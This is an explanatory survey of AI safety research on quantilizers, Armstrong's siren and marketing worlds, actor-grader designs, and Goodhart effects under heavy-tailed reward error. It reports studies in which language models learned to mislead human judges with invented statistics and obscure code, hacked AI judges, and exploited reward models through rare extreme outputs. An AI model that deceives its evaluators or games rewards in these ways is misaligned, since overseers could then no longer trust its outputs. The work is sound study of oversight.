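If a person would cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 1% will cause one at most once in 10,000. The designers do not need to know which action is disastrous, and the bound holds even if that action scores highest on the proxy, in which case a maximiser would choose it every time.

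Best-of-n sampling with n = 100 keeps the disaster under the same limit, since each of the 100 draws has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. But no other method with the same cap on harm achieves a higher expected score than quantilizing, according to MIRI's announcement *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), because quantilizing gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

The railway controller shows how the choice of q matters. As before, the trusted distribution assigns a 1 per cent probability to a collision and divides the remaining probability equally among the other four outcomes.

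| q | Chance of a collision | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.54 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.79 |
| 25% | 4% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.81 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.00 |

The collision has the highest proxy score, so its probability reaches the limit in every row. Moderate quantilizing is still worthwhile because it removes mediocre outcomes faster than it adds risk. Once q is as small as the original chance of a collision, the guarantee gives no protection. Designers therefore need some idea of how common disasters are in the trusted distribution, even if they cannot say what those disasters would be.

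A quantilizer is also less likely than a satisficer to hand its task to a maximiser. If people rarely hand tasks to maximisers, that action has a low probability in the trusted distribution, and the bound keeps the quantilizer's probability of choosing it low, however well it scores.

The random choice is essential. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) considers agents that maximise a mixture of utility and typicality, meaning closeness to human behaviour. These agents tend to settle on one action, and nothing limits the harm if that action is bad.

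### What the bound requires

The bound guarantees little if the trusted distribution is itself unsafe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. This is safe without inspecting every apple, but someone has to supply a heap that is mostly sound. The paper leaves open where such distributions come from.

An obvious source is a model trained to imitate people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues studied a related safeguard, a KL penalty for moving away from trusted behaviour. They proved that the penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when it is measured against a Bayesian prediction of the trusted behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. In an unfamiliar situation, a cautious predictor has to give some probability to things the person would never do. The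 same problem would affect a quantilizer. If the person would cause a disaster once in a million actions but the model of the person puts the probability at one in a thousand, then q = 1% allows a risk of one in ten. The systems of 2024 were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, but Cohen and colleagues found signs of it when they trained a language model.

The trusted distribution must also stay the same once people start selecting from it. Readers of Carey's post discussed a school that picks teachers at random from those whose pupils' test scores exceed a threshold. This works as long as only a limited share of the high scores comes from teaching to the test. If every teacher responds to the rule by teaching to the test, that share is no longer limited.

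The bound also assumes that an action's hidden effects, those the proxy misses, can only be harmful. Suppose instead that half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. On average a person does neither good nor harm, but a quantilizer with q = 50% could happen to keep exactly the harmful half. Carey concluded that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation comes with a guarantee. If hidden harms are small and capped, full optimisation may be the better choice, because its possible losses are limited. Carey thought that unlimited effects in both directions were the right model for a fully general autonomous AI, which leaves quantilizing for narrower tasks. It was still unclear whether any important task met the conditions for quantilizing.

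Repetition weakens the guarantee too. A risk of one in 10,000 per decision becomes a total risk of about 63 per cent over 10,000 independent decisions. If the risk per decision were one in a million, the total would be only about 1 per cent.

The problem is worse when the harm comes from a combination of choices. For example, a trading system might either buy or sell a share each minute, with both equally likely under the trusted distribution. With q = 50%, the system always takes the option with the higher score. A particular sequence of 20 trades that would occur by chance about once in a million times can then become certain, although no single trade became more than twice as likely. Applying the quantilizer once to the whole sequence restores the bound but allows far less optimisation.

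*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extended the method to sequential decisions and gave a polynomial-time algorithm, so the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The extension generalises an approach to repeated games that assumes the harm in each round is independent of the harm in other rounds. The trading example breaks that assumption because the harm comes from the pattern of trades rather than from any one trade.

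### The cost in performance and later alternatives

The cap applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If a researcher would find a cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% would find it at most once in ten million. This is why *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* does not expect quantilizers or satisficers to be worthwhile safeguards: they restrict all of an agent's planning, including the safe parts. Taylor had suggested limiting the agent's impact only in a chosen domain, which would preserve more of the benefit but requires designers to know which domain matters. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

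*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) examined agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. Its quantilising agent chooses at random among states whose reward exceeds a threshold, rather than seeking the highest reward, which may be an error. How the agent could set that threshold itself remained an open problem.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules that tend to favour power, meaning that they keep more outcomes within reach. A quantilizer's random choice does not by itself remove this tendency. It avoids seizing resources only to the extent that such actions are rare in its trusted distribution.

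Another approach is to optimise at full strength and stop in time. In what Neth calls "chill optimization", people let the system pursue the proxy, switch it off when things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, though not its exact value. This can be difficult because the damage may appear only after a delay. The system must also let them switch it off.

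*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes an agent that normally optimises but hands control to trusted "mentor" policies whenever its estimate of future value falls to −1 or below. The paper proves that these handovers are rare, and that one must happen whenever a sufficiently short program could identify the present moment as the time to stop. The optimiser should therefore not be in control when a simply described kind of catastrophe would first be completed. This protection depends on the mentors never completing the catastrophe themselves.

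## Why inspecting imagined futures may not constrain the outcome (2014 onwards)

Designers who expect strange extremes can first picture the futures that an objective would reward and check that they like them. They can also ask the AI to describe the future it plans to bring about, and let it go ahead only if they approve.

Inspecting imagined futures fails if the designers never imagine the highest-scoring one. Asking the AI for its plan avoids that problem, because it shows them the future the AI has chosen. But if the AI chose that future because the designers would approve of it, their approval is poor evidence that the future is good.

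### What an inspection leaves open

Suppose 40 yes-or-no features completely describe a future, and inspectors have time to check 15 of them. Each possible set of answers fits 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) futures, which differ only in the 25 unchecked features. An inspector who approves a set of answers therefore approves every future that fits it.

Most of the approved futures may be fine. Suppose 34 of the 33.5 million are disasters, or about one in a million. An AI that picks an approved future at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of picking a disaster. But if the disasters score slightly higher than the rest, perhaps because they use fewer resources, an AI that maximises the score will pick one every time.

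The features of real futures are connected. If few children die young, the water is probably clean, so checking 15 features also provides evidence about features nobody checked. But people learned these connections from societies in which nobody was maximising a score. A strong optimiser can break them, as when an AI produces smiles without happy people.

### The argument from limited imagination

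Arbital argues that designers' failure to think of a bad maximum is weak evidence that there is none. An advanced agent searches a larger space of solutions than its designers can, so it may settle on one they never considered.

If designers look for a bad maximum in their objective and find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to spot one. Suppose they start out 50 per cent sure that a bad maximum exists. If they had a 90 per cent chance of spotting it, finding nothing should reduce their estimate to 9 per cent. If they had only a 5 per cent chance, it should reduce their estimate to 49 per cent. The more capable the AI is compared with its designers, the closer they are to the second case.

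Tests on a weaker version of the AI have a similar limit, because they show good behaviour only among the options the AI had at the time. Arbital calls this the context change problem. A proxy that matches true utility on almost every state people sample may still differ from it at the maximum.

The earlier arguments about neglected variables and competition for resources give reason to expect a bad maximum, but the argument from imagination does not show that one exists. It also does not apply where designers can list every outcome, as they can for the railway controller. In moderately complex cases, they can search by computer for bad solutions instead of relying on their own ideas. This helps to the extent that the search is as thorough as the AI's.

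### Defining the goal by what people would judge

If designers cannot foresee the best future, they might define it as whatever people would choose after enough thought. Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for this approach, in which designers specify a process for working out what is valuable instead of writing down the answer. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano described what he believed was the first precisely specified goal that did not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

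Christiano's proposal starts with a mathematical model of a particular person, inferred from records of how that person responds to what they see and hear. The model gets a hypothetical computer and a very long time to think, and the AI's utility function is whatever the model settles on. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining a number as "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰". The definition is exact even though nobody can carry out the calculation, and the hope is that an AI could at least approximate the result.

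This proposal prompted Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, to publish a warning in 2014 against any scheme that searches all possible future worlds for the one people would rate highest. He argued that such a search would be dangerous however carefully people did the rating.

### Siren worlds

Armstrong begins with a superintelligent AI that is malicious but securely confined. It can only design future worlds and show them to people, along with a plan for creating each one. If people approve a world, the plan goes ahead exactly as described. The AI must carry out every step honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds to show.

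People's inspection criteria are everything they would use to judge a future that an AI proposes, including their values, their measures and their ways of probing it. A whole future universe is far more complicated than any such criteria, so the AI can design a siren world, which people find irresistible but which contains terrible suffering they will not detect.

Armstrong allows for crude tricks, such as patterns of light that disrupt the viewer's brain, but his main example is a world that looks complicated and rather frightening at first, with a hint of something worth understanding. As the inspectors study it, they seem to learn more about their own values, including some they had never put into words. Whenever they have a doubt, a closer look resolves it and leaves them more impressed. The world also contains suffering, but at a level of complexity no human mind could examine.

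The malicious AI is only there to show that siren worlds are possible. If it could design one, that world is among all possible worlds, so an exhaustive search will find it even if no one intended harm.

### Marketing worlds

A siren world must contain both the suffering and the machinery to hide it, so siren worlds might be much rarer than worlds that look good because they are good. Armstrong accepts that if siren worlds were the only danger, someone who picked among the top-rated worlds might well get a good one.

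Armstrong thought marketing worlds were the bigger problem. A marketing world need not contain any hidden evil, but everything in it serves to impress the inspectors. He compared two superintelligences competing for the highest score on a scale they both know. One looks after people who are happy and free to do as they like. The other has lifelike puppets that will do or appear to feel anything it wants. The puppets will probably score higher, because free people do not spend their lives showing a possible observer how happy they are.

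More careful inspection may not help, because any check people add becomes part of the inspection criteria, which the search optimises for. For example, people could filter worlds with a summary score, run automated checks on those that pass, and then examine the remaining worlds themselves. Armstrong argues that the search would then select for worlds that do well at all three stages.

This reply is strongest for an exhaustive search. Suppose a new check catches 999 out of every 1,000 deceptive worlds. A search through all possible worlds will still find the ones it misses, but a search through a limited number is 1,000 times less likely to find one. A check that no bad world can pass would protect even an exhaustive search. Mathematicians have such checks for proofs, but nobody has one for the value of a future.

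One reader suggested that the AI should submit its designs in an open format, so that people or other AIs could work out whether the inhabitants were puppets. This would rule out Armstrong's example if the reviewers could recognise puppets from the design. They would still have to understand the design of an entire world and know which facts about it make its inhabitants' lives worth living.

### How far to search

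As a remedy, Armstrong suggested searching less by setting a standard for an acceptable world, one that people would call good or even great, and choosing at random among the worlds that meet it. Worlds that are extremely good at impressing people should be rare, so a random choice will probably miss them.

Another option is to draw a limited number of worlds at random and take the best. In the comments, Armstrong imagined that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. If a deceptive world always outranks an acceptable one, the result depends on the size of the search:

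| Worlds searched | Chance of finding an acceptable world | Chance of finding a deceptive world |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁹ | 10% | 1 in 10²¹ |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 63% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 10¹⁰² | almost 100% | 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| 10¹¹⁸ | almost 100% | 1% |
| 10¹²⁰ | almost 100% | 63% |
| 10¹²¹ | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Armstrong suggested searching 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds. There is almost no risk of a deceptive world at 10¹⁰¹ draws, and the risk reaches 1 per cent at 10¹¹⁸. That margin is enormous in number of draws but much narrower in KL divergence, which is logarithmic and rises only 17 per cent, from about 232 to about 271. Another 3 per cent makes a deceptive world almost certain.

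The figures are invented, and the remedy depends on a large gap between them. If one world in 10¹⁰² were deceptive, a search of 10¹⁰¹ worlds would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding one. A reader suggested that the gap might be small, because an AI with nearly correct values might create worlds that only look excellent, and such AIs may be more common than ones with fully correct values.

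Another reader proposed taking the first acceptable world drawn, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than taking the best of a limited number. If the draws are random, this is the same as choosing at random from all the worlds that pass. If one world in 10¹⁰² is deceptive, the rule cuts the risk from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. People can use the rule without estimating how common each kind of world is, but they still need that estimate to know how much risk they are taking.

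These methods assume that nobody is manipulating which candidates are drawn. If a malicious AI supplies the candidates, all of them may be deceptive, so choosing among them at random gives no protection. Like quantilizers, these methods need a starting range of mostly sound candidates.

Armstrong's last suggestion is to consider only realistic futures. For example, people might identify 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect humanity's future, such as which charities to support, and compare the results of every combination. The whole search would then cover 2²⁵ futures, the same number that the inspectors in the earlier example left unchecked. With so few candidates, a marketing world is unlikely to be among them, and because the decisions matter, there is a fair chance that some of the results will be good. In another of Armstrong's examples, the decisions are about which of 25 AIs to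 switch on. The method would then fail if any of those AIs was itself optimising for the inspection criteria.

### Does a better-looking world have to be worse?

A reader questioned why the top-rated world should be worse than a random acceptable one. The top-rated world is probably not the one with the highest true utility, but its true utility need not be below average. If ratings and true utility were unrelated among acceptable worlds, the top-rated world would on average be as good as a random one. People also design their criteria to track what they value, so the top-rated world should be better than a random one.

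Relaxing a criterion does not by itself improve the qualities it leaves out. A company that stops choosing staff by their exam results and picks at random instead will get kinder staff only if kindness and exam results trade off against each other, or if it selects for kindness in some other way.

Armstrong's answer relied on tradeoffs. For example, a world with as many bananas as possible will probably have no apples. Another reader suggested that the tradeoff appears only near the top of the ratings. Real improvements get harder as a world gets better, while fooling a human observer remains about equally easy, so at some point deception becomes the easier way to raise the rating.

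As an invented example, suppose the first real improvement to a world takes 1 unit of resources and each further one takes twice as much as the last, while a cosmetic improvement always takes 5 units and raises the world's rating as much as a real one. With 107 units, an optimiser that maximises the rating makes three real improvements and 20 cosmetic ones. An optimiser that maximises how good the world is makes six real improvements. The highest-rated world therefore has half the real improvements it could have had, but it is still better than it was at the start. It would be worthless only if the cosmetic changes did damage, for example by replacing people with puppets.

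The reader who asked for the argument noticed that people will have shaped most realistic futures, and that people act on values their formal criteria omit. A random realistic world may therefore be better than the top-rated possible world because human values helped produce it, rather than because the search was weaker.

Christiano thought Armstrong had misread his proposal, which used exhaustive searches only to find formal descriptions of physics and human brains, not to look for good worlds. He also asked why anyone would make the search more powerful than the process that evaluates its results. Armstrong's argument depends on that imbalance, which designers could avoid by limiting the search or making the evaluators more capable.

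### Agents that do not maximise a grade

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that many proposals create this conflict unnecessarily. They combine an actor, which proposes plans, with a grader, which scores them. Designers who want diamonds train the actor to find the plan that the grader rates as producing the most diamonds. The actor then has a reason to look for plans that make the grader overestimate the number.

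Turner illustrates the alternative with two versions of an imaginary child whose mother wants him to work hard. In the first, she makes him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, so he benefits from learning how to fool her. In the second, she makes him care about working hard. This child also compares plans and can make mistakes, but he has no reason to search for a plan that would trick his own judgement. If he expects friends who are talking about a video game to distract him, he walks away because he wants to learn, not because he wants a high rating for the decision.

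This objection accepts Armstrong's view of grading but denies that every capable agent must work that way. People can choose the best of a few plans without searching all possible plans for the one that feels best. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter. A critic noted that a grader could be perfectly safe if it gave a score of 1 to a single harmless plan and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed, and limited his claim to cases where designers want a plan they could not have specified themselves.

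A commenter replied that the problem returns during training. If an AI holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera and its trainers mistakenly reward it, they may teach it to value pictures of diamonds. So someone has to judge its behaviour well enough to instil the right value. The commenter also thought that graders could do better than Turner expected if they saw all the reasoning behind a plan, or even the AI's whole training history.

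Turner's approach would still make the graders' task easier, because they would need to judge only what the AI does in training, when it is weaker, rather than every plan it later thinks of. But the approach requires the AI's values to stay the same as it becomes more capable. Another reader argued that the more widely an AI or a person searches for plans, the more likely they are to find both a brilliant idea and one that fools them. Even an agent that values the right things therefore has to decide how widely to search.

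### Training that misled human judges

When Armstrong wrote, nobody had tested whether optimising for human approval makes people worse at judging the results. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small language models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

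The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One was specific to the task and had learned from human judgements of similar arguments. The other was general and based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different AI systems. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

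Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, without telling them which outputs came from before training and which from after. The judges had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
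|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

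Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly, for example with made-up statistics, and was less likely to contradict itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so judges had to rely on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3 per cent, but only the trained model's program passed every test the judge had written.

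Wen and colleagues presented this as a natural result of standard training. After examining the code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models were never given the passages, so they could not determine whether an answer was right. The question-answering model was given only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore make the model's arguments more persuasive but could hardly improve its accuracy.

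Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its score rose. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the model in the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

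*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that shortened inputs are common outside the richest laboratories, and that a reward model without the passage simulates people who have no time to check a long text. This reasonably describes some human supervision, but it also makes the result more conditional than the paper suggested. If the score cannot depend on whether an answer is right, training may make wrong answers more convincing, and people will accept more of them. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training meets that condition.

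Chandna and colleagues accept the general point that optimising for human feedback creates a reason to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. Lambert describes a related failure in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that it praised a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

### Giving evaluators help

Advice from a single AI does not necessarily make a judge more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which an AI adviser argued for an answer that was right half the time. Stronger advisers persuaded judges more often, whether or not the advisers were right, and so made the judges less accurate. In a debate, a second AI argues for the opposite answer and can point out the first one's errors.

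*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with advice from a single adviser in experiments with 507 people. The judges answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

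Even after a debate, the judges were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time on questions with only two possible answers. A weighted vote combining several people's judgements raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Discussion within a group was less reliable. In groups of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one, but the pattern reversed in more diverse groups.

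AI judges did not gain consistently from debate either. In one comparison by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could have been due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human and AI judges on claims about COVID-19. After a debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges.

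Armstrong's argument depends more on whether help for the inspectors keeps up as the AI under inspection improves. In the debates studied in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), greater general ability helped the overseer but not the system trying to evade oversight, which would favour the inspectors. But debate was only one of the paper's four tests, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that estimated success fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate did best for a given gap in ability.

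Help on everyday tasks has produced useful but limited gains. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people checking the paperwork in debt cases. The tool raised their accuracy by 6 per cent and cut their time by more than a quarter. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They also often left their own ratings unchanged after noticing a problem.

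Most of these experiments measure how well people or models judge material that nobody has optimised against them, whereas Armstrong worries about what happens once an AI has adapted to the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes language models trained to win an AI judge's approval. In one case, between training steps 101 and 150, the judge accepted 99.97 per cent of the wrong answers that the model finished and 97 per cent of those cut off by the length limit.

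Closer checking does not help if it looks for the wrong thing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that solve hard science problems by shortcuts, such as finding a number by repeatedly halving an interval when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. Every step may be correct, in which case a check for incorrect steps finds nothing wrong. Only about 42 per cent of the solutions that such a checker flagged actually used shortcuts. AI judges that looked for shortcuts directly did better, but missed them on problems they could not solve themselves.

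*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also tested debate directly under optimisation pressure, by training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its performance got worse. When a critic argued against the model's answers, the judge remained reliable throughout training, and the model reached a higher accuracy and kept it for many more steps. This is evidence against the view that an extra check merely changes the form of the deception. But the critic was also trained to win, and it too learned to exploit the judge unless the researchers constrained it.

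## How selection magnifies the errors in a proxy (2017 to 2025)

Selection can favour options whose scores are too high, even when the errors in the scores are random rather than the result of deception. Decision analysts described the simplest case in 2006. AI researchers later worked out when such errors only reduce the benefit of optimising, when they cancel it, and what else is needed for optimising to do harm.

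### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if its estimates are right on average, the chosen project probably ranked first partly because its value was overestimated, so the company should expect it to be worth less than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and argued that their own field did not appreciate it enough.

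The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes one of their examples, in which three projects are all truly worth zero. The estimate of each project's value has an unbiased random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. The effect grows with the number of options. If best-of-n sampling chooses among worthless options with the same kind of error, the winner's score averages 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000.

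Real differences in value between the projects reduce the disappointment, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the corrected figures. If each project is truly worth 1 more than the next, the company picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and should expect to be disappointed by 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation. With gaps of 3, the company picks the best project 98 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.07.

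In all these cases the company does at least as well by picking the highest estimate as by picking any other, but it is wrong to expect the result to match that estimate.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant treat this kind of error as one of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, expanding a classification that Garrabrant proposed in 2017. All four could affect a company that builds windmills, for example.

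A company might choose where to build a windmill by measuring the wind briefly at many sites and picking the one with the highest reading. That site is probably windy, but its reading was probably also too high by chance, so the windmill is likely to produce less than the company predicted. This is the regressional effect, which occurs with every imperfect measure. The optimizer's curse is an example of it.

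The extremal effect occurs when a relationship holds in the range where people observed it but breaks down outside that range. Near the ground, wind gets stronger with height, so height is a good proxy for wind speed. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. An optimiser that kept building higher would eventually leave the range where the proxy is reliable. A similar failure can occur even if one law holds everywhere, because people may have fitted too simple a formula to it. For example, a straight line can closely match a short stretch of a curve but be far off further along.

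In the causal effect, the optimiser's own action changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. If the company fills a windy valley with windmills, the windmills slow the wind, so accurate measurements taken beforehand no longer describe the valley. The optimiser can also change the measure directly, as when a teacher alters pupils' marks. This kind of failure requires an intervention and does not arise from merely choosing among existing options.

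The adversarial effect involves somebody else with different goals. A landowner who wants the company's rent might place the wind gauge in a gap between two buildings. The AI that designs siren worlds is also an adversary. Sometimes the reward creates the adversary. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India offered money for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

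Extremal failures best explain why strong optimisation leads to strange outcomes, because by definition they happen in unfamiliar conditions. Causal and adversarial failures can also produce strange outcomes, since an intervention or an opponent may create combinations that seldom arise on their own. But they don't always do so. Altered marks, for example, look just like ordinary ones. A regressional error alone usually leads to an ordinary outcome that somebody overrated.

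*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional effect does not resemble what Goodhart's law was originally about. The second objection is fair, because the monetary relationships in Goodhart's example collapsed after central banks tried to use them for control, whereas a regressional error is present before anyone acts. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim described regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation that people should be able to avoid. To do so, they have to know how much optimisation is too much, which for a random error depends mainly on how common its extreme values are.

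### Light and heavy tails

Suppose the proxy score is the sum of true utility and an independent random error. In the standard example, both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Eric Neyman's essay *How much do you believe your results* (2023) applies this model to a team that has tested 2,000 interventions, each in its own noisy trial. An intervention's expected true utility is half its score. On average, the top-scoring intervention will score about 4.9 and have a true utility of about 2.4.

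The proxy overstates true utility, but selecting harder still helps. An option can score 4 with 2 points of true utility and 2 of error, or with 4 points of one and none of the other. The even split is about 55 times as likely as either extreme, because under a normal distribution each extra point is much rarer than the last. A high-scoring option is therefore most likely to have some of each.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rarer so slowly that, once an error is large, a slightly larger one is almost as likely. For example, if an error drawn from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom exceeds 10, it has a 76 per cent chance of exceeding 11. By contrast, a standard normal variable that exceeds 4 has a less than 1 per cent chance of exceeding 5.

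In the table, true utility is standard normal and only the error changes. Each row covers every option that scores above a threshold.

| Threshold for the proxy score | Average true utility, normal error | Average true utility, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 15.03 | 0.10 |

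With heavy-tailed error, true utility rises under mild selection, then falls back towards the average of randomly picked options as selection strengthens. The larger variance of these errors doesn't explain the fall, because with a normal error of the same variance, expected true utility would be only a quarter of the proxy score but would still keep rising.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that true utility returns all the way to the unselected average under four conditions:

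1. The error is independent of true utility.
2. True utility has a finite average.
3. The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If two such errors have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for most of it.
4. The error's tail is heavier than that of true utility by a factor that grows faster than the score itself.

Their proof divides the options that pass a very high threshold into four groups by true utility. Options with very low true utility are rare, and they would need an even larger error to pass. Those with moderately high true utility also need a fairly large error, and that combination is less likely than a single huge error. Options good enough to pass with little error are rarer still, because true utility has the lighter tail. Most of the options that pass therefore have ordinary true utility and a huge error. Among ordinary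 options, slightly higher true utility barely improves the odds of passing, so those that pass are almost a random sample. In the example above, with a threshold of 100, an option with a true utility of 1 is only about 6 per cent more likely to pass than one with a true utility of −1.

Kwa and colleagues also proved a converse. It applies when the chance that an error above a given level exceeds that level by more than one point falls to zero as the level rises, as it does for normally distributed errors. Average true utility then grows without limit as selection strengthens, provided that true utility has a finite average and no upper bound.

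Heavy-tailed error also does little harm if true utility has a sufficiently heavier tail, because most of the highest-scoring options then really are excellent. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* thought this was usually true of charitable interventions. If the best one is 10 standard deviations above the average, normal measurement error hardly affects the estimate of its quality.

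### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers also rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from errors in a reward model. This can work well if the error is independent and light-tailed. Training with the penalty approximates the Boltzmann rule, whose factor exp(k × score) splits into exp(k × true utility) × exp(k × error). The rule therefore selects for true utility as strongly as it would without the error. If true utility is standard normal, its average rises by k. The error increases the KL divergence without any benefit, but relaxing the penalty still improves outcomes.

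Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence by very rarely producing an output with an enormous score. For example, suppose the scores follow the heavy-tailed distribution from the table. If the model raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from about one in a billion to 1 per cent, its average score increases by about 15 and its KL divergence is 0.15. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same increase with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the scores were normally distributed, the same KL divergence would allow an increase of only about 0.02.

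In the second case, the model behaves as it did before training 99,999 times out of 100,000. The penalty has kept it close to its starting behaviour, as the developers intended, and the reported score has risen sharply. But if true utility is light-tailed, its average hardly changes.

This theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that, under an ordinary penalty, the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, which could still improve true utility. They were more worried about methods that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. A model that has reached the target can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme and its other answers worse. Capping the reward would remove this problem, but can introduce another where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped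 rewards would have no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real rewards are heavy-tailed using two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used the larger one, Starling, to score 16,000 passages written by a chatbot. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, but its scores for the chatbot's text, which is closer to ordinary use, showed no sign of a heavy tail.

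They then ran an automated search for text that Starling would score highly. A chatbot that produced the highest-scoring text found 1 per cent of the time would have gained only about 0.02 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13. Selecting the chatbot's better answers would have gained far more at the same divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it could have missed extreme scores.

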